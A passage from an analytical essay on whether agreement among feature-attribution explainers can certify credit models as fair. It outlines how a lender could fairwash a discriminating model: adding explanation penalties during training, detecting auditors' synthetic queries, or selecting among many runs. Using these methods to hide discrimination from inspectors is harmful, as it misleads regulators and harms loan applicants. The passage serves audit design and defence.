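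LIME and KernelSHAP both rely on artificial records, and a lender could train one detector to recognise both kinds. Some measures of explanation quality have the same weakness. One common measure is how far the model's output moves when the features identified as important are changed. Rawal and colleagues point out that, if the features are changed in a suitable way, this measure can favour exactly the explanations that LIME or SHAP produces, so an inspector who used it to check LIME might only be repeating LIME's own calculation.

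An adversary can also create dependence between explainers that have little in common. The lender adds one explanation loss for each explainer it expects the inspector to use:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_C+\lambda_1\mathcal L_1+\dots+\lambda_6\mathcal L_6 .$$

Training software can minimise this sum as easily as a single penalty if every term is differentiable. SmoothGrad could stand in for LIME, which is awkward to differentiate. Adding penalties may make the lender's model less accurate, but the drop may be very small because the network can satisfy all of them with one change, switching from the gender column to marital status, as Begley and colleagues' network did.

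A lender could even pass the tests without using an explanation loss, by training many ordinary models and submitting the one with the best-looking explanations. If 3% of its models passed all six tests by luck, training 100 would give it a 95% chance that at least one passed.

Importance rankings vary enough between training runs to make this plausible. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) surveyed 77 public datasets and found that in 68% of them, retraining the same kind of model with a different random seed could reverse the order of two features. They also proved, and checked by computer, that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete (ordering every pair of features) at once.

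The core of the proof compares two models from different training runs, one that relies more on income than on the debt-to-income ratio and one that does the opposite. A faithful ranking must put income above the ratio for the first model and below it for the second. But a stable ranking must be the same for both models, and a complete ranking can't declare a tie, so no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete.

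Caraker and colleagues conclude that SHAP-based audits for proxy discrimination are unreliable when features are correlated, because the verdict can depend on the random seed. This is a bigger problem for an inspector judging a lender's methods or its next model than for one judging a model already in use, since SHAP may describe that model's behaviour correctly even if a retrained version would behave differently. Running six explainers on the same model can't show how results vary between retrained versions, even if all six agree.

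Their remedy is to average SHAP scores over at least 25 separately trained models, which brought the rate of reversals below 1%. The average gives interchangeable features tied scores. An inspector could seldom use this method, because the lender would have to train the extra models honestly, and the result would describe a group of models, only one of which makes decisions.

### How often honest explainers disagree

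Explainers often disagree about ordinary models that nobody has tampered with, so disagreement is not necessarily suspicious. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explainers at work. Of these, 22 said they almost always ran more than one explainer on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the results conflict. They mostly judged conflict by comparing the top features, their order and their signs. Nearly all thought the raw scores from different explainers were not comparable.

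Krishna and colleagues then compared six explainers on tabular, text and image data. On a neural network trained on COMPAS, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with integrated gradients. These are the pairs that coincide exactly in a linear model. The gradient and integrated gradients disagreed strongly. For 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers, the feature rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other.

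A high score on *feature agreement*, one of their measures, may mean very little when a dataset has few features. The measure is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common. Their COMPAS data had seven features and they used $k=5$, so any two lists must share at least three. Two random lists would share $25/7\approx3.6$ on average, which is a score of 0.71.

Explainers generally disagreed more when the data had more features and the models were more complex. On news articles, most pairs of explainers gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored the same large regions, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of only 0.001 across individual pixels.

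Some of these conflicts arise because the explainers measure different things, so both can be right. But explainers can also contradict each other on points that users care about. Rawal and colleagues show a diabetes prediction in which the patient's body mass index raised the estimated risk according to LIME but lowered it according to SHAP.

People don't have a good way to settle such conflicts. In a second study by Krishna and colleagues, 25 participants compared pairs of explanations from the COMPAS network. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time when it was an option, and gradient times input 7% of the time. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well an explanation matched their intuition. An inspector who expects a lender to be fair could easily pick the reassuring explanation for similar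 reasons.

The study's best-known figure is that 86% of practitioners either used arbitrary rules of thumb or didn't know how to resolve disagreements. It comes from 14 people who said they had encountered the problem at work. Seven had personal rules, five had no method, and two used some measure of accuracy. This shows that no standard procedure was in common use among them, but the percentage is very uncertain.

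### Training a model to make explainers agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, tried to solve the problem by changing the model. They trained networks to be accurate and also to receive similar explanations from two explainers. Their aim was to spare data scientists an arbitrary choice, and they were not trying to hide anything. For explanations $E_1$ and $E_2$ of the same prediction, the objective is

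$$L=(1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}}-\lambda\big[\mu\,s(E_1,E_2)+(1-\mu)\,p(E_1,E_2)\big].$$

Here $\ell_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $p$ is the correlation between the two sets of scores, and $s$ is the correlation between their ranks. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much agreement matters, and $\mu$ divides that weight between ranks and raw scores. The plus sign before the second term in the published formula is presumably a misprint, since it would reward disagreement. Ranks jump when two features change places, so the team replaced them with a smooth approximation that training software can differentiate.

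The researchers trained networks with three hidden layers on bank marketing, Californian housing and electricity data, using the gradient and integrated gradients as the pair of explainers. They measured agreement by the share of feature pairs that two explainers put in the same order. On new housing data, agreement between the two explainers used in training rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not used in training, rose from 56% to 79%. Two random rankings would agree on half the pairs, so SmoothGrad and LIME went from agreeing little more than chance to agreeing fairly closely.

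The networks lost little accuracy. On the electricity data they lost less than two percentage points, and on all three datasets they stayed more accurate than a linear model. Accuracy fell further as agreement increased, so a developer can choose the balance between the two by setting $\lambda$.

Schwarzschild and colleagues checked whether consensus training made the explainers agree only by making their explanations meaningless. They added columns of random numbers to the data and counted how often at least one of these appeared among the top five features. For LIME on the electricity data, this happened for 11.8% of predictions before consensus training and 9.1% after. For SmoothGrad on the bank data, the rate fell from 43.1% to less than 1%. Random rankings would have put at least one such column in the top five more than 98% of the time.

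This is good evidence that the explanations still contained information, but not that they gave useful features the right importance. A column of random numbers is an easy case, because it doesn't help a model make accurate predictions. Gender in a loan model is harder, since it may improve the predictions a great deal and the lender may want to hide that the model uses it. The team had no correct explanations to compare with and did not try to hide a sensitive feature.

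The training also made the networks more nearly linear, which could mean they had become easier to explain. But agreement hardly improved when the team made other networks similarly linear with an ordinary penalty on large weights, so the training must also have changed something more specific to the pair of explainers.

Agreement among explainers is weak evidence for an inspector because developers can adjust it during training, and adjusting it for two explainers affects others. A lender could add Dimanov and colleagues' penalty on gender to the same objective, aiming for a network on which explainers agree closely and all rank gender low. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test this combination, but both parts have worked separately.

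### Agreement and faithfulness

Explanations can agree with each other without being *faithful* to the model. Suppose a lender's model approves men who earn more than €30,000 and refuses everyone else. Two explainers might both report that an approved man got the loan because he earns more than €30,000, leaving out that the model also requires applicants to be men.

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) defines two measures of faithfulness. *Consistency* is the chance that another person who gets the same explanation also gets the same decision. *Sufficiency* is the chance that another person to whom the explanation applies gets the same decision, whatever explanation that person receives. If a model approves men who earn more than €30,000 but rejects women who do, and half of the applicants earning that much are women, then "earns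 more than €30,000" has a sufficiency of only 50% as an explanation for a man's approval. Adding "and is a man" raises it to 100%.

A perfect score on one of these measures doesn't protect against fairwashing, because an explanation can determine the decision exactly and still give the wrong reason for it. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent. Because SHAP values are additive, two people with identical values must have the same output. This also holds for Slack and colleagues' two-part classifiers, yet SHAP often failed to rank race first on them.

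Measures of faithfulness can also contradict each other. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that three established criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One of them, *infidelity*, tests how well the attributions predict changes in the output. The other two concern a set of features $R$ that an explanation singles out, where $s(x)$ is the model's score for the decision it made:

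$$\text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x^{R}),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R}).$$

The input $x^{R}$ keeps only the features in $R$, and $x^{\setminus R}$ removes them. A good explanation should have a low value for sufficiency, because its features are enough to produce the score, and a high value for comprehensiveness, because the score falls without them. (This version of sufficiency differs from Dasgupta and colleagues' probability of the same name.)

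The two can conflict, as in this invented example. A lender's score for refusal rises by 0.6 if an applicant's record contains "female", "wife" or both, and by 0.3 if their income is low. A married woman with a low income therefore scores 0.9.

| Feature named by the explanation | Score if only that feature stays | Score without that feature | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
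|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Low income | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Sufficiency ranks gender above income as an explanation, but comprehensiveness ranks income higher and gives gender no credit, because "wife" produces the same penalty when the gender entry is removed. With harmless values as the reference, SHAP would split the 0.6 penalty equally between gender and marital status, giving each 0.3, the same as income. A flip test on this applicant would also miss the problem unless the inspector changed "wife" together with gender.

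Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight criteria in one notation and found that the criteria differ in three choices: which altered inputs to compare, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the results. They argue that no choice is correct for every purpose. A list of important features can stand for several different claims, so no one can test whether it is accurate until it is clear which claim it makes.

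When American lenders refuse credit, they must send a notice stating the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose those reasons. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's refusal score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 on their own, and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 into two shares of 2, so a notice with two reasons would name missed payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason in the notice. If the figure for credit use were a mistake, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it.

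Explainers that divide joint effects in this way would all choose the same two reasons. They would agree because they share a rule for assigning credit, and that rule may not suit an applicant who wants to know what to correct. An inspector also has to choose the criterion before seeing the results, because a lender free to choose among eight criteria could pick the one that favours its own explanation.

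### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that explainers that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, can all agree on a score that gives no information about how the model behaves near the person in question. *Complete* means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for that person and its average output over reference data. *Linear* means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

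The main step is easy to follow for a model whose output depends only on age. Linearity means that the other features play no part in the score for age, and completeness then leaves only one possible value for it:

$$\phi_{\text{age}}=f(x_{\text{age}})-\mathbb E\big[f(X_{\text{age}})\big].$$

Suppose the model's output is 0.5 at age 40 and rises by 0.02 a year between 35 and 45. Someone who controls the model can keep those outputs and change the ones at other ages to get any average they like. If the average is 0.5, every complete and linear method gives a 40-year-old a score of zero for age, although being a year older would help her. If the average is 0.2, they all give her 0.3, although the model treats people close to her age exactly as before. SHAP and integrated gradients give the same score in each case, provided they use the same baseline data.

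So no test based on such a score can beat random guessing for every model in a moderately rich class, which includes most neural networks. The theorem is about what people can infer from methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Caraker and colleagues mistakenly describe it as a proof that the two properties can't coexist, but SHAP and integrated gradients have both.

The theorem has limits that matter for fairness audits. It guarantees only that some bad models exist, and it concerns one person at a time. In the age example, applicants of other ages would not all have zero attributions, so an inspector who added up the sizes of the attributions over thousands of people would see that age mattered. The proof also assumes a continuous feature. Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to features with more than a few distinct values, but recorded gender usually has two.

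They therefore also tested networks that nobody had designed to mislead. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested how well each method showed whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test, so agreement between them would have been poor evidence on either question. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

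Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by changing the feature and looking at the output. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, they can calculate how many random changes an inspector needs. In their example, an inspector checks whether changes of up to 5% in ten features can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 queries give a better than 90% chance of finding such an effect if it exists, with no false alarms. By the same formula, a single feature needs only five queries. For a feature with two recorded values, the equivalent is a flip test.

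Popoola and Sheppard make the much broader claim that no explainer limited to querying a model can certify the model's explanations as fair. They call explanations fair if people who are alike in every relevant respect get the same distribution of explanations, whichever group they belong to.

The proof sketch generalizes the two-part classifier, and it works only if the explainer's queries differ from real applications. A lender would need two separate models to give fair answers about real applicants in an audit and make unfair decisions about the same applicants in practice. The construction therefore fails if the inspector queries the model on real records or uses decisions the model has already made.

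Popoola and Sheppard's definition causes a second difficulty. If an explainer gives two models the same explanation for every person, the explanations are fair for both models or for neither. If only the overall mix of explanations is the same, an inspector could tell the models apart by comparing the explanations for similar people from different groups. The claim makes more sense if "fair" describes how the model actually decides, but the definition applies to the explanations.

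Their survey also overstates the earlier work it builds on. It credits Anders and colleagues with proving that no explainer based on axioms can reliably distinguish fair models from unfair ones. The theorem in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* concerns two models with the same outputs on all real data. Both models therefore have the same approval rates, and the theorem doesn't address whether an explainer can tell a fair model from an unfair one. A narrower version of the 2026 claim still holds and is useful: an explainer that relies on inputs the lender can recognise can't certify the lender's model.

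### When agreement does help

Using several explainers can protect against someone who can change the input but not the model. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, averaged the heatmaps from relevance propagation, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation. The attacker knew the network's weights and which explainers went into the average, and could alter each photograph slightly to try to produce a chosen heatmap. Across a hundred images, the average resisted this better than any single explainer. Attacks on one explainer also transferred poorly to others, so an inspector who chose an explainer at random or kept the choice secret would have some protection too.

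Their theoretical argument is that the average has a smaller squared error than a typical explainer, unless all the explainers give identical results. This assumes that there is one true explanation that they are all trying to estimate. The benefit also depends on independence. Suppose each of $J$ explainers gives gender its true importance plus a shared error $c$ and a separate random error with variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error of their average is

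$$c^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{J}.$$

Averaging more explainers reduces their random errors but not the errors they share. If a lender retrains its model so that gender's score falls from 0.4 to about 0.05 in all six explainers, their average will also be about 0.05. Rieger and Hansen left out attackers who can change the model's weights, which they considered less realistic. But changing the weights is the obvious method for a lender that builds its own model.

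Multiplying LIME's scores by SHAP's hides a useful disagreement between the two methods. Averaging the scores can hide it too, although race would stay visible in the average. An inspector should look at the separate scores before combining them.

Conflicts between explainers are useful but unreliable evidence of manipulation, because explainers often disagree about models that haven't been manipulated. If 30% of models are manipulated, and explainers conflict over the sensitive feature in 90% of those and 40% of the others, a conflict raises the chance of manipulation from 30% to 49%. That justifies further tests but not an accusation. A conflict would be more informative if the inspector knew how often the same explainers disagree about ordinary models trained on similar data.

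Agreement among explainers is strongest as evidence when nobody has a motive to deceive, as when a team debugs its own model. Shared gradients and assumptions can still mislead the team, but nobody is trying to make all the explainers fail together. In the invented example, agreement lowered the probability that the model discriminates from 30% to 8.7%, even with explainers that always err together.

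A small risk of deception removes most of the benefit of independence. Suppose the six explainers err independently on ordinary models, but 1% of the lenders with discriminating models have trained those models to pass all six, with the same 95% success rate. After six clearances, the chance of discrimination is 0.8% instead of 0.005%. If 10% of those lenders cheat, the chance is 7%. In that case, a seventh explainer that the cheating lenders had also trained against would leave the chance at about 8%. A different kind of check with the same error rates, which they had not prepared for, would cut it to 1.7%.
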